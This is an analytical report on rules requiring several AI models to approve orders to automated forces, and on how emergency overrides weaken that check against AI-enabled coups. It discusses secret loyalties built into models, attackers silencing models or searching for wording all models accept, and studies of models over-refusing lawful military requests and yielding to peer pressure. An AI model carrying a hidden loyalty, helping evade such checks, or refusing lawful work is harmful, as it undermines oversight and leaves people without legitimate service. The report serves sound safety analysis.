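# Emergency overrides of rules that require several AI systems to agree before force is used

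## What a concurrence rule protects against, and what an override does to it

A concurrence rule requires a set number of independent AI models to approve an order before it takes effect. It is a possible safeguard against a coup that uses automated security forces, meaning police or military systems that carry out orders with few or no people who could refuse. The models would provide the check that reluctant soldiers and officers have provided in the past. But any such rule will sometimes hold up a lawful and urgent order, so a government that adopts one will probably also want an override, an authorised procedure that lets an order take effect without the approvals it would normally need. Whoever controls the override can then use force without any model's agreement.

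### Why coups have needed many people

In a military coup, senior officers send units to take key buildings and announce that they are in charge. In an executive coup, or self-coup, a leader who already holds office packs the courts and the legislature with loyalists until no check on the leader's power remains. In the AXRP podcast interview *Tom Davidson on AI-enabled Coups*, Davidson, a researcher at Forethought, gives Venezuela as the best example of an executive coup. Both kinds of coup depend on other people's cooperation.

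Davidson draws on Naunihal Singh's book *Seizing Power* to explain military coups. Singh argues that soldiers do not want to fight their own side, so each tries to end up with the winner by guessing what the others will do. Plotters try to influence those guesses. They capture a radio station and broadcast that the generals support them, or they call the top commanders to a meeting, declare that everyone present has agreed, and watch whether anybody objects. A minority can win this way, and Davidson thinks a tenth of the military might be enough, provided the rest never find out how many of their colleagues would have resisted.

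Plotters need only enough people to make success look certain, not a majority of the army. The check on them is that each of those people can refuse, stall or reveal the plot.

In a recent case, South Korean President Yoon Suk Yeol declared martial law on 3 December 2024, and commanders sent troops to the National Assembly and the National Election Commission and organised arrest teams for politicians. A Seoul court has since sentenced five of those commanders to between nine and 18 years in prison, according to The Korea Times' *Ex-military commanders get severe prison terms for martial law roles* (2026). Martial law ended within hours, after lawmakers broke through a blockade of heavily armed soldiers and police and voted to repeal it (Kim, *South Korea's Supreme Court upholds prison sentence for Yoon*, 2026). The plan needed the cooperation of several senior officers, and some refused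 their orders. Forethought's *Policy ideas to ensure responsible government deployment of AI* says these refusals probably prevented something worse. That claim can't be made with much more certainty, because no one can know what would have happened if every commander had obeyed.

The law supports the refusal. Ghiotto (2025) argues that US service members have a duty to disobey unlawful orders as well as to obey lawful ones, and that a president's personal immunity from prosecution would not make an order to stage a coup lawful. An officer who obeyed such an order could be prosecuted even if the president could not. The legal scholar Jack Goldsmith, quoted in Lawfare, calls the threat of criminal punishment for subordinates a very powerful check on officials.

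### What automation takes away

Forethought's *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), by Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar, is the main statement of what happens when the soldiers are machines. Even dictators, the authors argue, have had to rely on soldiers, civil servants and workers. AI that can replace those people removes the dependence. They see three dangers:

- Singular loyalty: the AI openly serves one leader. In one of their scenarios a head of state insists that military robots obey him as commander-in-chief. The designers train the robots to follow both the law and the leader, and never settle which comes first in a conflict.
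- Secret loyalty: the AI appears to serve the institution and actually serves someone else. A company's chief executive could have one generation of AI systems build a hidden allegiance into the next, until a military buys the result.
- Exclusive access: a few people have sole use of AI that is far better than anyone else's at hacking, weapons design or strategy.

These dangers make a coup possible in several ways. A leader can order obedient robots to carry it out, a developer can activate a hidden loyalty, a hacker can take over the fleet, or someone with a large enough lead in AI can build a private force in secret. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) has a similar list and adds that a cyber-attack on an automated army can give the attacker control of it, whereas a conventional attack could only destroy it.

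The argument assumes AI well beyond what existed in April 2025, and most of it also assumes that governments put such systems in charge of real force. It does not assume that governments automate everything. According to the paper, coups have succeeded with a few battalions when the plotters could keep other units from intervening.

Punishment also becomes less effective. *Law-Following AI* uses the phrase "AI henchmen" for government AI agents not designed to obey the law, and warns that they may follow unlawful orders much more readily than human employees would. Goldsmith's check relies on fear of prison, and as Lawfare points out, nobody can meaningfully punish an AI henchman.

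Developers could instead train the models to refuse. Anthropic's *Claude's Constitution* (2026), which sets out how the company wants its Claude models to behave, asks Claude to regard itself as one of the "many hands" that illegitimate seizures of power have required, and to refuse to help with one as a soldier might refuse to fire on peaceful protesters, even if the request comes from Anthropic. A concurrence rule extends that idea to models from several developers. But *Corporations Constitute Intelligence* (2026) points out that this constitution covers Anthropic's mainline, general-access models and not the ones it supplies to the US military. A state that buys a model for its security forces therefore can't assume the model will refuse anything. It would have to ask for refusal in the contract and then test for it.

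### Several vendors are not several vetoes

Forethought recommends that governments buy AI for critical systems from multiple independent providers, so that if one provider has made its systems secretly loyal, those systems alone are not enough for a coup. It adds that having many suppliers gives little protection if they all use AI from the same developer to design or pilot their weapons.

The report suggests two ways to structure command. Autonomous weapons could be split into small groups under many different officers, so that a general can command a large force only through human subordinates. Or large groups could act together, but only on orders that several people have approved, with more approvals for bigger changes of objective and perhaps a court that can veto unlawful orders. The report proposes using several vendors and requiring several human approvals, but does not propose requiring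 the vendors' models to agree before an order takes effect.

Suppose five vendors each supply a fifth of a drone fleet, and one vendor's model is secretly loyal to a plotter. The plotter then controls a fifth of the fleet, which may be enough for a coup, judging by past ones. If all five models must instead approve every order to the whole fleet, the corrupt model can block orders but can't launch anything by itself. The rule also matters when a president gives an openly unlawful order. If one model refuses, he loses the use of a fifth of his drones with the divided fleet, and all of them under the concurrence rule.

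A concurrence rule can require *unanimity*, where all *n* models must approve, or *k-of-n* approval, where at least *k* must. A plotter has to corrupt or deceive *k* models to push an unlawful order through, while corrupting *n* − *k* + 1 is enough to block a lawful one. With five models, those numbers are five and one under unanimity, and four and two under a four-of-five rule.

Actual purchasing looks more like *k* = 1. In May 2026 the US War Department, as the Defense Department now calls itself, announced agreements to put eight companies' AI on its classified networks, partly to prevent "vendor lock". Its research chief, Emil Michael, said the military would never again depend on one model as it had on Anthropic's, according to Defense One's *Pentagon will ‘never again’ rely on a single AI provider, official says* (2026). An Oracle executive in the same article expected different models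 to do different jobs, including targeting. Federal News Network's *DoD strikes deals with major tech firms to deploy AI* (2026) noted that it is unclear how the department will use the new tools. The stated motives are supply and flexibility, and nothing in the announcement requires two models to agree. If anything, the ability to swap one model for another makes a refusal easier to get around, because an order then needs only one model that will comply.

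The closest proposal to a concurrence rule in this literature comes from Davidson's AXRP interview. He suggests that two developers' systems could share each robot, with OpenAI's model controlling it and Anthropic's able to shut it down. If one model had a hidden loyalty, there would be little reason to expect the other to share it. The second model has a veto, but the robot keeps operating if that model goes offline, whereas under a concurrence rule force could not be used until the model responded and approved. Forethought's later list of policy ideas for more people to think through includes "multi-party authorization schemes" for autonomous weapons and caps on how much autonomous force one human can command.

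Judging from public documents, no state appears to operate a concurrence rule, though a military could keep one secret. The rule is so far a proposal without a track record, so evidence on overriding it has to come by analogy from industrial safety devices, emergency procedures and constitutional emergency powers.

### An invented state with five models

In a hypothetical state, five developers have each trained their own AI model. The law requires all five models to approve any deployment of automated forces inside the country, but allows one official to override them in an emergency.

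Without the override, how much protection the rule gives depends on whether the models' mistakes are independent. Suppose each of the five models would wrongly approve one unlawful order in ten. If their mistakes are independent, all five would approve only one unlawful order in 100,000 (0.1⁵). If the models share training data or a common flaw, the rate could be as high as one in ten.

The rule also has to cover all the forces. Davidson says in the same interview that a plotter who secretly controls 10% of an automated military could succeed if the other 90% defaults to inaction in a constitutional crisis. A concurrence rule produces inaction when the models disagree, and a unit outside the rule would face an army that can't move until five models approve.

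A *false veto* is a model's refusal to approve a lawful and legitimate order. *Deadlock* occurs when the required approvals do not arrive, whether through refusal, disagreement or silence. Three more terms come from neighbouring fields. An *interlock* is a device that physically prevents an action while conditions are unsafe, like the switch that stops a microwave oven when the door opens. A *bypass* is a way to defeat an interlock, whether the designer provided it or a worker improvised it. A *waiver* is an official's written exemption from a required review or approval.

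Once the override is added back, someone who wants an unlawful deployment no longer needs to fool five models. They need one official to invoke the override, or to be that official themselves. Forethought concedes that a powerful leader could remove many of its proposed safeguards on the way to seizing power. Part of its answer is that many people who would take power are opportunists who act only when they see a clear chance. An override written into law gives them such a chance.

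### The parts of an override

How much protection survives depends on details that the words "may override them in an emergency" leave out. An override has five elements.

- The *trigger* is the condition that must hold, or that someone must declare to hold, before anyone may use the override. "Three of the five models have been unreachable for ten minutes" is something outsiders can check. "A grave threat to public order exists" is an official's opinion. Forethought expects scrutiny to weaken in a crisis, so a trigger of the vaguer sort opens the override just when fewest people are checking.
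- The *holder* is the person or body with the power to use it: one official, two who must act together, a committee, a court.
- The *scope* is the set of orders and forces that the override reaches. Moving 20 unarmed drones to a flooded town and sending the whole fleet to the capital are both deployments inside the country.
- The *duration* is the time until the normal rule applies again.
- The *record* is what the procedure writes down, and also who keeps it and who gets to see it. South Korea's courts found that Yoon had falsified the official proclamation of martial law, to hide his failure to let the Cabinet deliberate, and later destroyed the document, as Kim reports. A record in the holder's own hands is a weak one.

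The invented state's law specifies who can override the concurrence rule but is vague about when. If the same official also decides what counts as an emergency, the emergency condition doesn't constrain them. The law also doesn't specify the override's scope, how long it lasts or what record must be kept, and these omissions favour the official who holds the power.

Overrides also differ in how they deal with the missing approvals. One kind suspends the rule. The official declares an emergency, and for the next 48 hours, say, automated forces act on orders that no model has approved. These include orders nobody had thought of when the emergency was declared, so limits on the suspension's scope and duration are nearly the only protection left.

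Another kind of override replaces the missing approvals with human ones. If one model is offline, a judge might examine the order in its place, so the order would still need five approvals, four from models and one from a person. This keeps most of the protection that comes from requiring several parties to agree. There is an important difference between replacing an offline model and overruling one that has refused, since a refusal is evidence about the order and a network fault usually isn't. A law could permit the first and forbid the second. It would also have to specify who picks the humans, because five replacements who all answer to the president amount to one approval.

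The last kind exempts a class of orders in advance. Parliament might decide that shooting down foreign missiles never needs the models' approval, because there is no time to ask. Nobody has to declare an emergency, and there may be no sign afterward that the exemption affected the outcome. The danger then lies in who decides whether an order belongs to the class. Forethought suggests, as a speculative idea, a ban on fully autonomous weapons firing on a country's own citizens, with use inside its borders allowed only against foreign invaders or AI systems. Under such a rule, a leader who wants to clear a crowd from a square has a reason to call its members foreign agents. The invented state already has an exemption of this kind. Its rule covers only deployments inside the country, so the models don't have to approve sending the fleet to the border or anything the fleet does on the other side.

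## How requiring agreement produces deadlock and delay

The invented state's five models can each be reliable and still block many lawful orders between them. How many depends on *f*, the share of lawful orders that each model wrongly refuses. Each model approves a lawful order with probability 1 − *f*. Unanimity needs all *n* approvals, and if the models' mistakes are independent, the chance of getting them all is (1 − *f*)ⁿ. The chance that a lawful order fails is therefore

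1 − (1 − *f*)ⁿ

If five models must all agree and each independently wrongly refuses 2% of lawful orders, the panel will block 1 − 0.98⁵, or 9.6%, of them. Out of 1,000 lawful orders, about 96 would fail, compared with 20 for a single model. When the error rate *f* is small, the failure rate for *n* models is close to *n* × *f*, so each added model raises it by almost *f*. Ordinary error alone would give a government a reason to use its override on nearly one in ten lawful orders.

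### Allowing one dissent

A four-of-five rule blocks a lawful order only if at least two models wrongly refuse it. The chance that none refuses is 0.98⁵, or 90.39%, and the chance that exactly one does is 5 × 0.02 × 0.98⁴, or 9.22%. That leaves a 0.38% chance that the rule blocks a lawful order, or about four orders in 1,000.

The drawback of a four-of-five rule is that it lets more unlawful orders through than unanimity does. If each model wrongly approves one unlawful order in ten, as before, unanimity lets through a share of 0.00001. A four-of-five rule also lets an order through when exactly four models make the mistake. This can happen in five ways, with a combined chance of 5 × 0.1⁴ × 0.9 = 0.00045, which raises the total to 0.00046.

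The looser rule therefore blocks 92 fewer orders per thousand but makes a very small risk 46 times larger. Whether that is a good exchange depends partly on how officials use the override. If they override 96 blocks in every thousand orders, they will probably come to treat overriding as routine, as operators of industrial machines have done with safety devices. A plotter could then use the override to get an unlawful order through without any model's approval. A four-of-five rule with four overrides per thousand orders may well be safer in practice than a unanimity rule with 96.

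A lone dissenter is sometimes right, though. *Owned Edits to a Shared Decision Rule* (2026) describes tests in which several parties voted on changes to a rule they shared. A harmful change passed when only two of three votes were needed, because the two parties it didn't affect voted for it, but requiring a unanimous vote meant that one mistaken party could block a correct change.

Ullah and Serwadda (2026), in *Vibe Coding on Trial*, tested unanimous AI panels on a harmless task. Six models judged whether 492 AI-written database queries were correct. They formed every possible panel of one to six models, and a panel accepted a query only if every member called it correct. Single judges varied widely, and some accepted more than 60% of the wrong queries. Panels of four or five accepted far fewer wrong queries, but also fewer correct ones, because each added judge could veto a query.

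Intermediate thresholds can work well. In *Beyond Consensus* (2025), 14 models checked the output of six others. With majority voting, the largest error for any of the six was 14.8%. It fell to 2.8% when four objections were enough to reject an output.

### When the models make the same mistakes

The calculations above assume that the models make mistakes independently. If all five always err together, they block 2% of lawful orders, whatever the threshold. That is less than the 9.6% blocked under unanimity when mistakes are independent, but more than the 0.38% blocked under four-of-five. Under both rules, the share of unlawful orders approved rises to one in ten.

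Real models fall somewhere in between. *Selective Verification in Multi-Agent Orchestration with Large Language Models* (2026) represents this with a shared failure: in some fraction of cases one cause changes every model's error rate at once, and otherwise the models err independently. Suppose 1% of lawful orders contain some wording that makes all five models refuse, and 1% of unlawful orders contain a deception that works on all five. Each model's overall error rates stay at 2% and 10%. Per 100,000 orders of each kind, the results are:

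| Approvals needed | Lawful orders blocked, independent errors | Lawful orders blocked, 1% shared failure | Unlawful orders approved, independent errors | Unlawful orders approved, 1% shared failure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 of 5 | 9,608 | 5,900 | 1 | 1,001 |
| 4 of 5 | 384 | 1,099 | 46 | 1,031 |
| 3 of 5 | 8 | 1,001 | 856 | 1,646 |

Even this small shared failure removes nearly all of unanimity's advantage over a four-of-five rule in stopping unlawful orders, and unanimity still blocks more than five times as many lawful ones. Requiring the fifth approval still helps against a plotter who has to corrupt the models one at a time.

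Measured correlations suggest that 1% is, if anything, optimistic. For *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, Kohli (2026) gave nine models from seven families 1,000 questions about whether one sentence follows from another, and compared their answers with the majority view of 100 people. All nine were wrong on 51 questions, while independent errors would have produced less than one such case. Kohli calculates the number of effectively independent votes as *n* / (1 + (*n* − 1)φ), where *n* is the number of models and φ is the average correlation between their errors. With φ at 0.39, nine models count as about 2.2 votes and five as about two. The questions were ambiguous and each model got around a third of them wrong, so the figures won't carry over to military orders. But shared difficulty explained only a small part of the panel's shortfall.

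Buying models from different developers reduces shared errors somewhat. *SynthAVE* (2026) measured an error correlation of 0.53 between models of the same family and 0.34 across families. More accurate models may not help. Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, compared more than 350 models and found that the more accurate ones had more correlated errors, even when they came from different companies. Agreement is also weaker evidence than it looks. In *Unanimously Wrong* (2026), when all eight candidate answers to a medical question agreed, they were wrong 13% to 22% of the time on three standard tests and 79% of the time on a much harder one.

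### How often models refuse lawful military requests

Two studies from 2026 measured refusals of lawful military requests, and their results are very far apart.

*ARMOR 2025* (Johns, Jin and colleagues, 2026) tested 21 models on 519 multiple-choice questions drawn from US military texts on the law of war, the rules of engagement and ethics, and counted every refusal as a mistake. Most models refused no questions. Qwen 3 Next 80B refused the most, with nine refusals (1.7%). Refusals tended to come on high-consequence questions, such as when troops may engage a target or how they must treat detainees. Those are the subjects on which a rule requiring agreement would matter most.

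For *Measuring and Eliminating Refusals in Military Large Language Models*, FitzGerald, Bates and colleagues (2026) had US Army veterans write 221 realistic queries that an AI model might treat as unsafe. The 31 public models they tested refused between 25.8% and 98.2% of the queries. Some also returned blank replies, which the researchers attributed to filters running outside the model. Claude 4.5 Sonnet returned blank replies 12.8% of the time. The researchers work for EdgeRunner AI, which builds military models and so has an interest in showing that general-purpose ones refuse too much.

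Most of the gap probably comes from the choice of questions. FitzGerald and colleagues picked queries likely to provoke a refusal, while Johns and colleagues screened theirs to avoid violent content. Neither sample represents ordinary orders. Under the unanimity formula with five models, a refusal rate of 1.7% blocks 8.2% of lawful orders, and a rate of 25.8% blocks 77.5%.

Neither study asked a model to approve an order, and neither covers police work. A model can also answer and still cast a false veto, if it wrongly judges a lawful act to be forbidden. The best models in the ARMOR test answered 95.4% of questions correctly, so even for them wrong judgements were much more common than refusals. A government could train its models to refuse less, but those models would probably approve more unlawful orders too.

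### Waiting for the slowest model

Under unanimity, an order takes as long as the slowest approval. If each of *n* models independently answers in time with probability *p*, all of them do so with probability *p*ⁿ. If five models each meet the deadline 99% of the time, all five meet it only 95.1% of the time, while at least four meet it 99.9% of the time.

If each of five models wrongly vetoes 2% of lawful orders and answers late 1% of the time, a lawful order fails to get its approvals in time in 14.0% of cases when all five must approve, and in 0.84% when only four must. Both figures again assume that these failures are independent.

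AI models can differ greatly in speed. *Reaching Agreement Among Reasoning LLM Agents* (Ruan, Wang and colleagues, 2025) reports how long three models took on the same problems. On competition mathematics, the fastest took 5.8 seconds per round, the middle one 29.4 and the slowest 370.6. A government couldn't fix this by dropping one slow model, because the slowest changed from round to round. On easier mathematics problems, DeepSeek-R1 was slowest in half the rounds and GPT-5-mini in 42%. The researchers' system stops waiting once enough models agree, which cut average delay by a factor of 1.2 to 20 and kept accuracy within 2.5%.

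A concurrence rule can use the same method if it needs fewer than *n* approvals. When the rule requires four approvals from five systems, the fifth answer can't change the outcome once four have approved. A unanimity rule requires waiting for every answer unless one system refuses.

### Why a model may not answer at all

Models go offline quite often. Notebookcheck's *ChatGPT and Claude downtime* gives reported uptime over 90 days of 99.64% for ChatGPT and 99.4% for claude.ai, or about 8 and 13 hours of downtime. If five models each had claude.ai's uptime and failed independently, at least one would be unavailable for about 64 hours over the same period.

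AI systems don't always fail separately. On 3 September 2026, Claude, Grok and ChatGPT all had outages within a few hours. According to Xinhua's *Major U.S. AI platforms hit by near-simultaneous outages* (2026), OpenAI blamed a routing error, Anthropic an infrastructure problem, and SpaceXAI an outage at its computing centre in Memphis. All three had problems at the same time for roughly half an hour, based on the times given there and in CircleID's *ChatGPT, Claude and Grok Suffer Overlapping Service Outages*. If they had been three of the invented state's five models, and all had stopped answering, even a three-of-five rule would have deadlocked.

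Nobody has shown that the outages had a common cause, but rival developers can share facilities. Anthropic, for example, rents the Colossus 1 data centre from SpaceX (Constantin, 2026, *SpaceX rented Colossus 1 to Anthropic*). A military would presumably run its models on its own classified networks, so public outages are only a rough guide to how often they would fail. But five models in one government data centre would share its power supply and network connections, which could make them more likely to fail together.

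Other kinds of silence don't show up in uptime figures:

- A developer's update may change how a model judges orders. The state then has to take the model out of service while it tests the new version, or count votes from a version it hasn't tested.
- Jamming or storm damage can cut the link between the models and the forces. Copies of the models near the forces would help, but each copy is another thing to protect from tampering.
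- A vendor can withdraw, go bankrupt or lose its contract. Under unanimity, a single departure blocks every order until the state replaces the model or changes the rule, which also gives each vendor a strong position in any dispute over price.

Models are also more likely to fail to respond in an emergency. The earthquake or cyber-attack that makes an order urgent may also cut off the models, and an attacker can try to cause a deadlock deliberately.

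The effect of a model not voting depends on whether the rule counts approvals or objections. A rule that requires four of five models to approve an order gives the same result as a rule that lets any two of them reject it, provided all five vote. If two models are offline and the other three approve, the order fails under the first rule and passes under the second. A concurrence rule counts approvals, which protects against a plotter who disconnects the models likely to refuse, but also means that any outage could cause a deadlock.

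### Safety and liveness

Computer scientists who study how separate machines reach agreement distinguish *safety*, which means that nothing wrong ever happens, from *liveness*, which means that the system eventually does what it is supposed to do. For a concurrence rule, safety means that no unlawful order gets approval, and liveness means that every order eventually gets a decision. A system that never approves anything is perfectly safe in this sense, but it is useless because it also blocks every lawful order.

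Liveness requires only that a request eventually gets an answer, so a prompt refusal satisfies it even if the refusal is a false veto. A deadline that turns silence into a refusal after ten minutes would satisfy it too. Neither helps an official whose lawful order has failed. The official needs a stronger property, that lawful orders eventually go through, and an override provides it by giving up the models' guarantee of safety.

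In experiments where AI agents have to agree, the main weakness has been liveness, which is the ability to reach a decision at all. *Can AI Agents Agree?* (Berdoz, Rugli and Wattenhofer, 2026) tested whether groups of 4, 8 or 16 agents could agree on a whole number between 0 and 50. Each agent began with a random number and had no reason to prefer any outcome. In every round the agents proposed a number, explained it to the others and voted on whether to stop. The game ended when two-thirds voted to stop, or after 50 rounds. It succeeded if all the honest agents then held the same number and one of them had started with it.

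The researchers ran 600 games with no saboteur, using Qwen3-8B and Qwen3-14B, and only 41.6% succeeded. Qwen3-14B succeeded in 67.4% of its games and Qwen3-8B in 15.8%. Groups of four succeeded 46.6% of the time and groups of sixteen 33.3%. Most failures were timeouts. Telling the agents that saboteurs might be present lowered Qwen3-14B's success rate from 75.4% to 59.1%, even though there were none. When the researchers added saboteurs, they mostly stopped the honest agents from agreeing and rarely led them to a wrong number.

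These results are weak evidence about concurrence rules because both models are small and come from one family, and the saboteurs followed a single strategy. The task was also harder than voting under a concurrence rule, since the agents had to negotiate over 51 possible numbers. Under a concurrence rule, each model answers yes or no and a simple program counts the answers, so the models don't have to persuade each other. The effect of the warning may still carry over, since a state would surely tell its models to watch for plotters, and that could raise the false-veto rate.

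Much of the failure also seems to come from leaving the agents to work out their own procedure. Anand and Pappas replied to the study in *Resilient Consensus in Agentic AI* (June 2026), using a standard result from the 1980s. When every machine can talk to every other, an algorithm for agreement exists if there are at least 3*B* + 1 machines in total, where *B* is the number of saboteurs. Their agents, built on the small model Llama 3.2 3B, often failed to agree even when this condition was met. When Anand and Pappas added a classical filter, which discards the *B* highest and *B* lowest proposals before each agent sees them, agreement rose to about 100%.

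Each setting had only 10 to 30 trials, and the saboteurs pushed towards extreme numbers, which the filter is designed to remove. The researchers accept that a subtler saboteur could evade it. The filter also can't be applied directly to yes-or-no votes, which have no extremes to remove. But the reply supports having ordinary software run the procedure and asking the models only for their judgements.

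It also seems better for the models to vote without seeing each other's answers. Hu and Qu (2026), in *Social Pressure Breaks Majority Voting in LLM Safety Panels*, asked six models whether pieces of text were unsafe and took the majority verdict. When the models voted independently, the panel wrongly flagged 21.6% of harmless items. When each model first read a message in which six invented colleagues called the item unsafe, the panel flagged every harmless item. When the invented colleagues abstained instead, it flagged 43%. The models gave in to pressure towards "unsafe" about 75% of the time and towards "safe" only 17%. If real votes have a similar effect, showing one model's false veto to the others could turn it into five vetoes.

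Models that vote separately can't correct each other. Ruan and colleagues found that seeing other agents' reasoning raised a weak model's score on a general-knowledge test from 43% to 79%. The stronger DeepSeek-R1 improved only from 62% to 63%, so a panel of strong models might lose little by voting separately.

### Needing the override less often

A state can reduce the number of deadlocks before it has to decide who may override them.

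The rule can require fewer approvals when an order is less dangerous. Two might be enough to send 20 unarmed drones to a flooded town, but sending armed ones to the capital might require all five. With the error rates used above and independent mistakes, a two-of-five rule blocks fewer than one lawful order in a million, but it approves about 8% of unlawful ones. It is therefore suitable only where a mistake does little harm and is easy to reverse. Someone also has to classify each order, and a plotter could split a large operation into steps that each look harmless. The models should therefore see what earlier orders have put in place.

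A rule can make stopping easier than starting by requiring several models to approve an action before it begins but letting any one of them halt it, much as in Davidson's proposal for a shared robot. An order to stop would then never have to wait for votes. But the unanimity formula also applies to false stops. If each of five models wrongly halts 2% of lawful actions, together they halt 9.6%, and officials will want a way to restart those actions. Halting can also do harm, for instance halfway through an evacuation.

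Spare models reduce the risk that a decision stalls because one model doesn't answer. Suppose a sixth model can stand in for any one of the five that doesn't answer. If each answers in time 99% of the time, at least five of the six will do so 99.85% of the time, compared with 95.1% for five models and no spare. The spare should replace only a model that hasn't answered. If it could also replace one that had refused, unanimity would in effect become a five-of-six rule, and an official could look for a model that would approve. The law should fix the order in which spares step in, so that someone who disconnects a model can't choose its replacement. Spares also need separate power and networks. Ticong (2026), in *ChatGPT, Claude, Grok, and Gemini Hit by Rare Overlapping Outages*, likewise notes that switching to a second vendor does little for businesses when several vendors fail at once.

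Letting officials reword and resubmit a refused order would clear up some false vetoes, but an official with unlimited attempts could search for wording that all five models accept. One party in the *Owned Edits* tests did something similar when it made nine proposals, watched how another party voted, and estimated the other's private limit at 37, when the true figure was 38. Allowing only one resubmission, with the earlier refusal attached, would make such a search much harder.

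Finally, the state can fix in advance what its forces do while votes are missing. A drone might return to base, or hold its position without firing. A tolerable default makes a deadlock less urgent, because waiting another ten minutes no longer means that nobody is in control. Choosing the default is harder for forces that protect something. If every unit goes home when the models don't vote, the army becomes inactive, as Davidson warns. Units guarding the legislature would need a different default, such as staying at their posts and keeping the entrances open to legislators.

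## Why the override can become the easiest way in

An override gives a plotter a second way to get force used. The plotter can try to corrupt the models or target the official who may act without them. Better models don't protect that official, so the arrangement is only about as secure as the less protected of the two.

### Adding up the two routes

Let *a* be the chance that a plotter can corrupt one model, meaning get it to approve an unlawful order. Let *q* be the chance that the plotter can get the override's holder to push the same order through, whether by bribery, threats or deception. If all *n* models must agree and each one's failure is independent of the others, the plotter wins over the whole panel with probability *a*ⁿ. The plot fails only if the panel and the holder both resist, which has probability (1 − *a*ⁿ)(1 − *q*). The chance of abuse is therefore

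1 − (1 − *a*ⁿ)(1 − *q*)

With five models and both chances at one in ten, the panel alone would let the plot through one time in 100,000. With the override, the chance is 10.0009%, about 10,000 times higher, and nearly all of it comes from one person. Adding a sixth model lowers the chance to 10.00009%, while halving *q* lowers it to about 5%.

Changing the assumptions about the models makes little difference. Under a four-of-five rule, the chance that at least one route works is 10.04%. If 1% of deceptions work on every model at once, the chance under unanimity is 10.9%. The two routes don't have to be independent either. A president might choose both the holder and the vendors, which would make the two likely to fail together, but the chance that at least one route works is always between *q* and *q* + *a*ⁿ, or here between 10% and 10.001%.

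The result depends heavily on *q*, and the figure of one in ten is invented. For the override to be as hard to abuse as the five models, *q* would have to be about one in 100,000, and it is hard to see how anyone could establish that about an official. The law would also outlast the first person to hold the power. If five people hold it in succession, each with an independent one-in-ten chance of being corruptible, the chance that at least one of them is corruptible is 41%. Naming deputies so that somebody is always available raises the risk immediately. If three people can each use the override alone, a plotter has a 27% chance of finding at least one who is corruptible.

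In a self-coup the leader may already be the holder. Then *q* is 1, and the number of models is irrelevant.

### An attacker compares the routes

The formula assumes that corruption happens by chance, but a deliberate attacker can compare both routes and choose the easier one. Suppose it takes 10 units of money, time and risk to corrupt a model and 15 to corrupt the holder. Corrupting five models takes 50 units, so the attacker corrupts the holder instead. If the state adds a sixth model, corrupting the panel takes 60 units, but corrupting the holder still takes 15. Until abusing the override takes more than 50 units, adding another model gives no protection against this attacker.

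The holder won't always be the easier target. An official can report a bribe, whereas a secret loyalty planted in a model might go unnoticed for years. If all five models run on software from one supplier, corrupting them all might be little harder than corrupting one. But an attacker can learn from the law who the holder is, and can try to mislead a holder they can't corrupt. An honest official who believes a false report of an invasion will use the override just as a corrupt one would.

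### Manufactured deadlock

An override exists to break deadlock, so deadlock is the obvious trigger to write into the law. Whether that trigger restrains anyone depends on what counts as deadlock.

If a refusal counts as grounds for using the override, it restrains nobody, because honest models that refuse an unlawful order make the override available for that order. The better the models are at recognising unlawful orders, the more reliably the override becomes available for such orders.

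If only silence counts, a plotter whose order the models would refuse has to keep at least one of them from answering. Under unanimity one is enough, and it doesn't matter which. If *d* is the chance that the plotter can corrupt or delay any given model so that it fails to answer, the chance of silencing at least one is 1 − (1 − *d*)ⁿ, which rises with every model added. With *a*, *d* and *q* all at one in ten:

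| Models, all of which must approve | Chance of corrupting them all | Chance of abuse if the override needs no trigger | Chance of silencing at least one |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10% | 19.0% | 10.0% |
| 3 | 0.1% | 10.1% | 27.1% |
| 5 | 0.001% | 10.0% | 41.0% |
| 6 | 0.0001% | 10.0% | 46.9% |
| 10 | 0.00000001% | 10.0% | 65.1% |

A silence trigger does help, because the plotter must silence a model as well as control the holder. With five models, the chance of doing both is 4.1%, compared with 10% for an override that has no trigger. With ten models it rises to 6.5%, because the models added for safety also give the plotter more targets. A four-of-five rule does much better, because the plotter has to silence two models. The chance of that is 8.1%, so the chance of abuse through the override falls to 0.8%.

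These figures probably make the trigger look safer than it is, because delaying a model should be much easier than persuading it to approve a coup. If the plotter can silence any given model half the time, at least one of five will be silent 97% of the time, and the trigger gives almost no protection. A corrupt holder may not even need to attack a model, since they could wait for an ordinary outage. The state also has to decide who certifies that a model is silent. If the holder does, they could use the override by falsely claiming that one is.

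A saboteur could work more slowly by making one vendor's model wrongly refuse 10% of lawful orders instead of 2%. Officials would have trouble telling this from ordinary error, and the panel would now block 17% of lawful orders instead of 9.6%. Without approving anything unlawful, the saboteur would have given officials many more reasons to use the override.

### Abuse among routine uses

Frequent overrides also make an abuse harder to find. With the blocking rates used earlier, officials would override about 96 of every 1,000 lawful orders under unanimity and about four under a four-of-five rule. Suppose that under each rule somebody also uses the override once for an unlawful order. A reviewer would have to find one bad use among 97 under unanimity, compared with one among five under the four-of-five rule.

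If the reviewer has time to investigate ten uses fully and picks them at random, the chance of catching the one abuse is about 10% under unanimity and 100% under four-of-five. Quick screening doesn't solve this. Suppose a screening test flags 80% of abuses and wrongly flags 5% of proper uses. With 96 proper uses and one abuse, it will produce about five false alarms, so a flag will indicate a real abuse only about 14% of the time. With four proper uses and one abuse, a flag will indicate a real abuse about 80% of the time. The test is equally accurate in both cases, but reviewers who see mostly false alarms will probably stop taking flags seriously.

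Hospitals have had this problem with exceptions that let staff open patient records outside their normal permissions. Staff at one hospital used the exceptions so widely and recorded such uninformative reasons that auditing the log for misuse was not feasible.

A log of routine overrides can hide the preparations for an attack on the capital, such as moving drones a little closer over several weeks, changing who receives their reports, or taking a model that often withholds approval out of service. Nobody could hide an order to send the whole fleet there, but by the time that order comes, it may be too late for a review to help.

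### Beanstalk: a high threshold that one attacker could meet

Decentralised finance projects run lending and trading as programs on a blockchain, a public ledger maintained by many computers. These programs carry out any instruction that satisfies their rules, without a person who might hesitate, so they are a fair comparison for automated forces. Many of these projects also have emergency powers. Elem and Talmon (2026), in *Legitimate Overrides in Decentralized Protocols*, warn that such powers create another opening for attack and abuse.

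Beanstalk issued a digital coin meant to stay worth one US dollar. Changes to its program normally went through a standard voting process, but Beanstalk also had an emergency procedure. Halborn's *Explained* says this procedure let a proposal with two-thirds of the votes take effect after 24 hours. *Governance Hacking* adds that this happened "with no oversight", meaning that nobody had to confirm there was an emergency once the vote and the wait were over.

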